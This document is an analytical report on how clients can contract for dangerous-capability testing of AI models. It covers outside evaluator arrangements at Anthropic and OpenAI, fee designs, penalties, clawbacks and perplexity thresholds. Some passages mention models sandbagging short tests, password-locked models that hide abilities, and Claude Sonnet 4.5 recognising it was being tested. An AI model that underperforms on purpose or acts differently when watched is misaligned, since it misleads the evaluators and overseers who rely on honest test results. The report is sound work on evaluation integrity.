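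In the United States, companies have mostly set the terms themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. By the end of November, they had announced the following arrangements.

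| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assessing the company's risks, incidents and practices | Six people with access like that of employees; can publish without approval |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on behaviour | Early stage; Anthropic pays |
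| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Finding out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysing models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish findings |
| OpenAI | METR | Assessing alignment and monitoring | Two assessments, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site |

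METR's terms with Anthropic are the strongest. According to NDTV, METR's staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction. Reuters reported that in the negotiations beforehand, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish.

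OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that evaluators may receive snapshots from training, source code, data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right would be valuable under a threshold fee, because the client needs to know whether a low score came from testers who could not do their job.

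Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee not pre-approved by OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

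Staff may also be afraid to help. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An engineer who knows of a better scaffold could save testers weeks of work, so a client should write into the contract a protected right for staff to talk to testers.

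These arrangements give outsiders more time than they had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they give METR far more information. But most of them cover alignment, monitoring or documents the developer has already written, rather than the search for the highest score on a dangerous-capability test. The developers can also end the arrangements. A client could copy their terms on access and publication, but it would have to add terms for elicitation.

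### Objections to outside testers

Contractors can argue that outsiders do not know the model well enough to draw out its full capabilities. Suppose the outsiders' inexperience lowers the model's average score in the example from 56 to 51. The contractor's chance of earning the fee then rises from 6.7% to about 40%, and the expected fee from 1.3 to 8 million dollars. That is still much better for the client than the 18.7 million under weak testing, but the increase gives the contractor a reason to be unhelpful. The client could require the contractor to hand over the scaffold, prompts and settings behind its best published results on similar tasks, and to answer questions throughout the testing.

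Outsiders do not always do worse than the developer's own staff, as the GPT-4 Turbo case showed. The staff may have settled into one way of using their model, and a new team may try methods the staff have never considered.

The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss, because evaluators who work for several laboratories may reveal secrets unintentionally. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR for this reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The METR team inside Anthropic also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. Such barriers protect the contractor but weaken the test somewhat, since the team cannot ask those colleagues for advice. In most cases, testers can measure a model's skill at cyberattacks without knowing its architecture, so withholding it seems acceptable.

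Delay matters most to a company racing to release a product. Twenty business days is about a month, and if the developer keeps changing the model during that time, the testers' results will no longer apply to the finished version. Testers who start early on a snapshot can build their scaffold and practise before the final model arrives, and then need to repeat only the main tests. A government that has commissioned a model for its own use can also schedule the month of testing between delivery and payment.

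Good testing is expensive, especially with large token budgets and back-checks. But if it cost 2 million dollars, that would still be far less than the extra 17.3 million the client could expect to pay for a weakly tested model with an average score of 56. Good testing is worth less to the client for a model that averages 30 or 90, because the result is hardly in doubt. The client could start with a short test and pay for the full one only if the score might plausibly reach the threshold. A sandbagging model could score low on the short test and so avoid the full one, so the short test should include some training.

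A model may also recognise an outsider's test and hold back. G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, which relays a Guardian article, describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it thought it was being tested and asked its testers to be honest about it. Anthropic, which tested the model with the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, found this kind of awareness in about 13% of transcripts from an automated testing system. The company took the exchanges as a sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

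Contractors' tests have the same weakness, so this is not a reason to leave the testing to them. Their one advantage is that they hold records of real use and can turn them into convincing tasks, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on its staff's old coding requests. Outside testers could do the same if the contract gave them those records, with private information removed. Even a large archive might contain little material suitable for testing cyberattacks, which few ordinary users request. The testers would then have to build simulated networks detailed enough to pass for real ones, and train the model on worked answers in case it still recognised the networks as simulated.

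## Fee designs that weaken or reverse the incentive

Outside testers make a low score harder to fake, but the contractor in the example would still earn 20 million dollars for a low score. The client could also change the fee by dropping the reward for low scores, rewarding thorough testing, or penalising weak testing.

### A flat fee

The simplest change is to pay the contractor an agreed fixed fee for the AI model, whatever its score. In the two-action model, a fixed fee is the best choice when hiding a capability does enough harm. A contractor that tests weakly then gains only what it saves on tokens and staff, instead of $17.3 million.

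The multitask theory described earlier supports the same conclusion, since Prendergast (1999) says it predicts that explicit performance pay will be rare in complex jobs.

The flat fee does not pay for restraint. Removing the dangerous ability costs the contractor 12 million dollars in lost business, so it will leave the ability in. The client could pay for restraint separately, for example by offering 13 million dollars for filtering hacking material out of the training data and then inspecting the data. But the client would have to choose the method itself, and it might pay for filtering that leaves the ability intact.

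A contractor on a flat fee may still want a low score to avoid the cost of extra safeguards. The client could remove that motive by paying for the safeguards.

### Paying for elicitation work

The client could instead pay the contractor for documented elicitation: tokens used, scaffolds tried, and staff hours spent improving prompts. This encourages more testing, and a high score doesn't reduce the contractor's fee.

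Paying for effort also encourages work that only looks like testing. A contractor could spend 10 million tokens per task on variations of one failed approach and send the client long logs as evidence. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) criticises a similar payment in a call-centre contract, where part of the fee depended on having enough staff on duty instead of on results. That criticism is fair because the client can measure how well the centre handles calls. It applies less to elicitation, since nobody can measure how much of a model's capability remains undiscovered.

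Random inspections can make such a payment more effective. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study an agent who can skip a costly safety step. The agent receives no pay if an inspection finds that it skipped the step, or if the omission leads to visible harm. If T is the expected pay, κ the cost of the step, β the chance of an inspection and α the chance of visible harm, the agent takes the step when

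T − κ ≥ (1 − β)(1 − α)T.

Suppose the client pays a flat 20 million dollars, thorough testing costs the contractor 2 million, and no resulting harm would ever reveal that a test was skipped. The contractor will test thoroughly if there is at least a 10% chance of inspection. The client needs to inspect only occasionally because most of the contractor's pay is at risk.

Without inspections, higher pay may not be enough to get safety work done. In Fallah and Jordan's model, the principal (here, the client) pays the agent a share of the value the work produces. If the AI model is worth at most 100 million dollars to the client, no share can get the agent to take a safety step that costs 2 million dollars when the chance of visible harm is below 2%. The chance may well be that low for dangerous capabilities, because an AI model can have one for years before anybody uses it.

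Fallah and Jordan also find that when inspections become more expensive, the principal should inspect less and pay more. In a case study with agents who differ only in inspection cost, the principal leaves many of the expensive ones uninspected. A contractor could therefore benefit from keeping its test records in a form that takes months to check. To prevent this, the client could specify the format of the records before work begins.

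Their model assumes that an inspection always shows whether the agent took the step, which is realistic for token counts but not for the search for a better scaffold.

### An award fee decided by officials

Under an award fee, officials would judge how seriously the contractor had tried to elicit the model's capabilities. They could mark the contractor down for a tight token cap even if the contract did not mention one. The contractor would have a reason both to test well and to impress the officials.

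Award fees in US defence contracts have a discouraging record. GAO examined a random sample of 93 award-fee and incentive-fee contracts in 2005. It estimated that the median award-fee contract had paid out 90% of the available fee, and that all such contracts together had paid out about $8 billion. Contractors received 70% or less of the available fee in only 9% of evaluation periods, and nothing in 1%.

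Four major weapons programmes paid their main contractors $1.7 billion in award fees despite large overruns.

| Programme | Rise in development cost | Share of available award fee paid |
|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41.2% | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47.3% | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30.1% | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | 99.5% | 74% |

The Defense Department often started programmes with unrealistic budgets and immature technology, so the overruns were not necessarily the contractors' fault. But a fee that stays near its maximum despite overruns gives a contractor little reason to avoid them.

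On about half of the award-fee contracts, officials also moved unearned money into a later period, a practice known as rollover, which gave contractors at least two chances to earn an estimated $669 million. Poor preparation doesn't seem to explain the leniency, since evaluation board members had received training on 88% of the award-fee contracts and the department had appointed people to monitor performance on 91%.

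Part of the problem was what officials assessed. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management criteria such as responsiveness to the customer and the quality of proposals. A client commissioning AI tests could make the same mistake by basing the fee on how well the test report is written.

Tighter rules later helped. In a 2009 review of 100 contracts at five agencies, GAO estimated that the Defense Department would save more than $450 million on 50 contracts by limiting rollover, and more than $68 million by using clearer criteria. But officials applied the rules unevenly. Some defence programmes still paid up to 84% of the fee for satisfactory work, and a scoring system at the Department of Energy's Office of Science could pay up to 84% to a contractor that had not met expectations.

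In one case, Department of Homeland Security officials called a contractor's communication egregious but still gave the contractor the minimum score that earned a fee, because they did not want to ignore its other work. They withheld the fee in later periods when the contractor failed to improve.

A contractor's incentive to elicit carefully depends more on the difference in fee between a good and a bad rating than on the total fee available. Suppose the client sets aside 10 million dollars for the fee, and careful testing costs the contractor 2 million more than careless testing. If lenient officials give a careful contractor 95% of the fee and a careless one 85%, careful testing earns only 1 million more, so the contractor will be careless. If a careless contractor received only 50%, careful testing would earn 4.5 million more. But officials would have to be willing to withhold that money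 from a company they work with every week, over a technical question the company understands better than they do.

### A bounty for finding capability

A bounty reverses the threshold fee by paying for a high score. Whether this is sensible depends on who receives it.

Suppose the client pays the contractor a bounty of 5 million dollars if the model reaches 50. Under full elicitation, a model that averages 56 has a 93.3% chance of earning the bounty, and one that averages 44 has a 6.7% chance. If the contractor removed the ability, it would lose about 4.3 million dollars in expected bounty, on top of the 12 million in business. The contractor would test hard, but it would also have a reason to make the model more dangerous.

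Paying the bounty to separate testers avoids this, because they did not decide what went into the model. The client still has to limit how far the testers can train the model and watch for collusion. A contractor on a flat fee could leave an ability in the model, tell a tester where to look and take a share of the bounty, without reducing its own fee.

The bounty also has to grow as dangerous models become rarer. If a careful search costs testers $1 million more than a careless one, and only a careful search would find the ability, the bounty must exceed $2 million when half of all models are dangerous and $10 million when one in ten is. The average payout per model is about the same in both cases, but when dangerous models are rare, testers may have to test many safe ones before they earn anything, which a small organisation might not survive. A modest bounty on top of fixed pay would reduce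 that risk but weaken the incentive.

### How large a penalty has to be

A client that keeps the threshold fee could penalise under-elicitation. If weak testing gains the contractor G and the client catches it with probability p, the penalty P has to satisfy

p × P > G.

If a contractor gains $17.3 million from weak testing and audits catch it one time in four, the penalty must exceed about $69 million to deter it, more than three times the fee. If weak testing also saves the contractor $2 million in costs, the penalty must exceed about $77 million. Without those savings, if audits catch weak testing half the time, the penalty must exceed about $35 million.

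The chance of catching a violation is the chance that the client audits the contract multiplied by the chance that the audit proves the violation. A client that audits half of its contracts and proves half of the violations in them catches one violation in four, the same share as a client that audits every contract and proves a quarter of the violations. Auditing more contracts takes only money, but proving a violation depends on the records the contractor has to keep and on how clearly the contract defines a violation.

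More audits are probably better than a bigger penalty. If a thorough second test costs $2 million, auditing all contracts instead of half adds an average of $1 million per contract and halves the necessary penalty. A $69 million penalty could bankrupt a small laboratory. Courts in many countries can also refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far out of proportion to the loss, and the client would find it hard to estimate the loss from a hidden capability that nobody has used.

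### Penalising a gap between two scores

Penalising the contractor whenever an independent team gets a higher score would sometimes punish honest work, because two honest tests rarely give exactly the same score.

Suppose both teams elicit the model equally well, and each score varies around the same average with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The client can allow for this variation by ignoring gaps up to a set size. The table gives the chance that the independent score exceeds the contractor's by more than this allowance for an honest contractor, an honest contractor whose auditor finds a scaffold worth another 10 points, and a contractor that weakened its test by 12 points.

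| Gap allowed | Honest contractor | Honest, but auditor finds a better scaffold | Weak tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 96% | 98% |
| 5 points | 19% | 81% | 89% |
| 10 points | 4% | 50% | 64% |
| 15 points | 0.4% | 19% | 30% |

No allowance reliably separates the last two contractors. If the client re-tests every model and allows 10 points, it needs a penalty of about $29 million to make weak testing unprofitable. An honest contractor would then lose an average of $1.1 million, most of the $1.3 million it could expect from the threshold fee. If the auditor found the better scaffold, the expected loss would be $14.5 million. Honest contractors would raise their prices to cover this risk or decline the work.

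Larger samples would reduce the random variation but would not remove the gap caused by the better scaffold. The testers also can't always tell what a gap means, as the false alarms in the auditing game showed. And the penalty would give the contractor a reason to hinder the second team, because any advice that raised that team's score could cost the contractor millions.

A gap penalty would also miss some of the worst offenders. A password-locked model scores low for both teams, so it leaves no gap.

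### Penalising a breach of the test procedure

It is safer to penalise a contractor for breaking a test procedure that both sides agreed on in advance. The procedure could set the token cap, the number of runs and the exact model snapshot. It could also require the contractor to report every run, keep complete logs, train the model on worked answers before the final test, and declare any training meant to lower the model's score. An honest contractor who follows the procedure can be confident of avoiding the penalty, even if somebody later gets a much higher score.

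The client can also withhold payment until somebody has checked that the contractor followed the procedure. *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design* (Miller and Clift, 2025) suggests that when a contractor on a weapons programme reports that a subsystem has reached a certain level of technical readiness, the government should pay only after independent validation. A client buying dangerous-capability tests could likewise have outsiders check the contractor's logs before paying.

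Under this design, a contractor can comply with every written step and still test badly, for example by using a poor scaffold. The procedure also has to keep up with new methods. An independent body could update it before each major test, with the client paying for any extra work. The contractor would then know the current rules before testing but could not keep using outdated ones.

A large gap between two scores is still a useful reason to investigate. The client could examine the contractor's records whenever an independent team scored more than 10 points higher, and impose the penalty only if it found a breach. Honest contractors would face an inspection 4% of the time by chance, which would be inconvenient but wouldn't threaten their business.

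### Taking the fee back later

A clawback lets the client recover the fee if someone finds the dangerous capability after payment. The contractor therefore has a reason to consider what others may find in the model, as well as what its own test shows.

A clawback alone is a weak deterrent, because a contractor that gets caught loses only money it should not have received. In the example, weak testing brings in an expected $18.7 million, while removing the capability brings in $6.7 million after the lost business. If a genuine removal never triggers the clawback, removal would be more profitable than weak testing only if the capability surfaced more than 64% of the time. For a contractor that has left the capability in, honest testing would be more profitable than weak testing only if that figure exceeded 93%.

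The client also has to prove that the model had the capability when the contractor tested it. An attack by criminals three years later would not prove this, because they may have trained the model further. The contract should therefore make the clawback depend on re-testing the stored model with the tools and limits of the original test, and treat an attack only as a reason to re-test.

By then, the contractor may be unable to pay, because it has gone bankrupt or because it won the contract through a subsidiary with few assets. The client can protect the fee by holding it in a separate account for, say, three years. But a contractor that needs an 8% annual return would value $20 million in three years at only about $15.9 million today, so it would ask for a higher fee. The withheld fee also would not cover a $69 million penalty. To secure that, the client would need a guarantee from a parent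 company, a bank or an insurer, and the contractor would pass on the cost.

A clawback can also discourage a contractor from reporting what it discovers after payment. Suppose its engineers find a hidden capability a year later. If reporting it means returning the $20 million, and concealing it carries a one-in-four chance of a $69 million penalty, concealment costs less on average, at about $17 million. The client would have to raise the penalty above $80 million or let a contractor that reports promptly keep part of the fee.

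Miller and Clift make the general point that early disclosure should cost a contractor less than concealment, and suggest safe-harbour provisions for early warnings. But if the contractor could keep too much of the fee, it might test weakly, collect the money and then report the capability. A safe harbour should therefore cover only contractors that followed the agreed procedure.

### Paying the contractor for an accurate forecast

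The contractor usually knows its model better than anyone else. A truth-revealing contract pays the contractor to share that knowledge by making an honest forecast its most profitable choice.

*The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses a scheme the Soviet Union introduced in 1971. Under the older system, factory managers understated what they could produce so that planners would set easy targets. The new system let each enterprise choose its own target and paid a larger bonus for a more ambitious one.

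Suppose planners start with a target of 100 units. Each extra unit that the enterprise promises adds 10 roubles to its bonus. Each unit it produces beyond its promise adds 7 roubles, and each unit short of its promise costs it 13. An enterprise that knows it can produce 120 units has the following options.

| Promise | Output | Added to the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 140 roubles |
| 120 | 120 | 200 roubles |
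| 130 | 120 | 170 roubles |

An enterprise earns the most by promising exactly what it will produce, because a promised unit earns more than a unit beyond the promise but less than the penalty for falling a unit short. If the enterprise is unsure of its output, its best promise at these rates is an amount it has a 50% chance of reaching. An enterprise that dislikes risk will promise less.

Economists also applied such ideas to public procurement in *Incentives in government contracts* (Reichelstein and Osband, 1984). *Innovations in Defense Acquisition* (Coughlan and Gates, 2009) gives a worked example for US defence contracts. The contractor chooses from a menu of cost targets, each with its own basic fee and its own share of any saving or overrun. A contractor whose actual costs are $4 million earns a fee of $772,500 if it chooses the $4 million target, but $710,000 if it chooses $3 million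 or $5 million. Misreporting by $1 million in either direction therefore reduces its fee by $62,500.

For the AI contract, the client could ask the contractor to forecast the model's score from independent testers. The client could then pay $5 million, minus $200,000 for each point of error in the forecast. Suppose the contractor knows that the model's scores average 56, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

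| Forecast | Independent score | Average error | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | Averages 56 | 3.2 points | $4.36 million |
| 44 | Averages 56 | 12.0 points | $2.60 million |
| 44 | Contractor weakens the model so that it averages 44 | 3.2 points | $4.36 million |
| 40 | Contractor makes the model score exactly 40 | None | $5.00 million |

In the first two rows, the contractor cannot influence the score and earns about $1.8 million more from an honest forecast than from a low one. In the third row, the contractor can influence the score, so a false forecast earns as much as a true one. Any other benefit from a low score, such as cheaper safeguards, would make the false forecast more profitable than the true one. The last row is an extreme case in which the contractor has complete control over the score and earns more than an honest contractor would.

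In Weitzman's analysis, an enterprise that can make up a shortfall through extra effort will produce at least what it promised if the effort costs less than the penalty. Soviet planners would have welcomed this because they wanted both the goods and a reliable plan, but an AI contractor that makes the score match its forecast defeats the purpose of the test.

The forecast must also not affect how hard the testers work. A contractor that could still earn the 20-million-dollar threshold fee would not forecast 56 if that might prompt the testers to search longer. The contractor should therefore submit its forecast sealed, and the testers and the client should open it only after testing. A forecast well above the independent score would then be a sign that the testers had missed something, and the client could order more work. But the client should not pay the threshold fee alongside the forecast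 payment, because the contractor would anticipate the extra work and lower its forecast.

Future contracts create a similar problem. Weitzman notes that enterprises may hold back if planners use this year's results to set later targets. The new scheme reduced this problem but did not remove it. A laboratory might forecast a low score and deliberately get one if it expected a high score to bring stricter terms in the next contract.

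There is little practical experience with these schemes. Weitzman called the Soviet scheme clever but reserved judgement until he could see how it worked, and cited reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it. Coughlan and Gates say that such theory has not been widely used in practice because economists tend to design a contract for each case, while procurement officials rely on standard rules. Sixteen years later, Miller and Clift recommended a related scheme for US weapons programmes, but their list of future work still included testing it and checking whether contractors respond rationally.

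### Training compute and perplexity

The client could also replace the capability score with a measure that needs little or no elicitation, such as training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. Paying the contractor for staying below a compute limit would encourage it to build a smaller model or train it for less time. The scaffolds, prompts and token caps used in testing would not affect the fee.

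Compute measures only what went into the model. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute, so a limit that seemed safe when the client signed the contract may not be safe a year later. A laboratory that filtered hacking material out of the training data would also earn no more than one that left it in.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a different measure, perplexity, to compare developers and set shared limits. Perplexity describes how well a base model, one that has not yet had its later training, predicts text it has not seen before. For each token, the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. If pᵢ is that probability for the i-th of N tokens, then

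log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of all the values of log pᵢ.

Lower values mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to about 47%.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures, measured mainly on its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged at scores below 0.8. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

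A client could adapt this by paying the contractor to keep log-perplexity above a set threshold. Testers would measure it by running the base model on a fixed set of text, with no need for a scaffold or a skilled attacker. But OpenAI acknowledges four limitations, each of which would cause problems in a contract.

Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their figures are hard to compare. The choice of text matters even within one company. OpenAI warns that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they trained on. thezvi adds that models divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a directly comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it used OpenAI's test data and the same way of dividing text. A client with one contractor could specify the test data and the way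 of dividing text in the contract, so this problem matters less for a fee than for an industry-wide agreement.

Perplexity also does not correspond to any particular task the client cares about. OpenAI says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. It expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. A client therefore could not work out which perplexity value corresponds to a score of 50 on the cyberattack test. If a contractor removed the model's hacking skill but left its other abilities alone, the model's perplexity might hardly change, and the contractor would earn nothing for removing the skill.

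The most serious limitation of a threshold fee based on perplexity is that perplexity does not capture improvements made after the base model is complete. OpenAI gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. The fee would have treated the two almost alike. It would also encourage contractors to seek dangerous improvements in later training, where they would not affect their pay.

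Some text is unpredictable, so nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. OpenAI expects that as models approach that floor, smaller changes in perplexity will bring larger gains in ability. If the contractor's fee fell by the same amount for each 0.01 drop in perplexity, it would then fall too little for the most dangerous improvements.

Some of these problems affect compute even more. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes, writing in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity reflects at least the progress that improves the base model. Developers can also misreport either figure.

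Both measures are more useful for deciding when to test than whom to pay. The contract could require the contractor to notify the client whenever training compute rose above a planned amount or log-perplexity fell below a planned value. The client would then send in testers before training continued. The notice would not affect the contractor's fee. Improvements in later training would not trigger a notice, so the client would still need to test the finished model.
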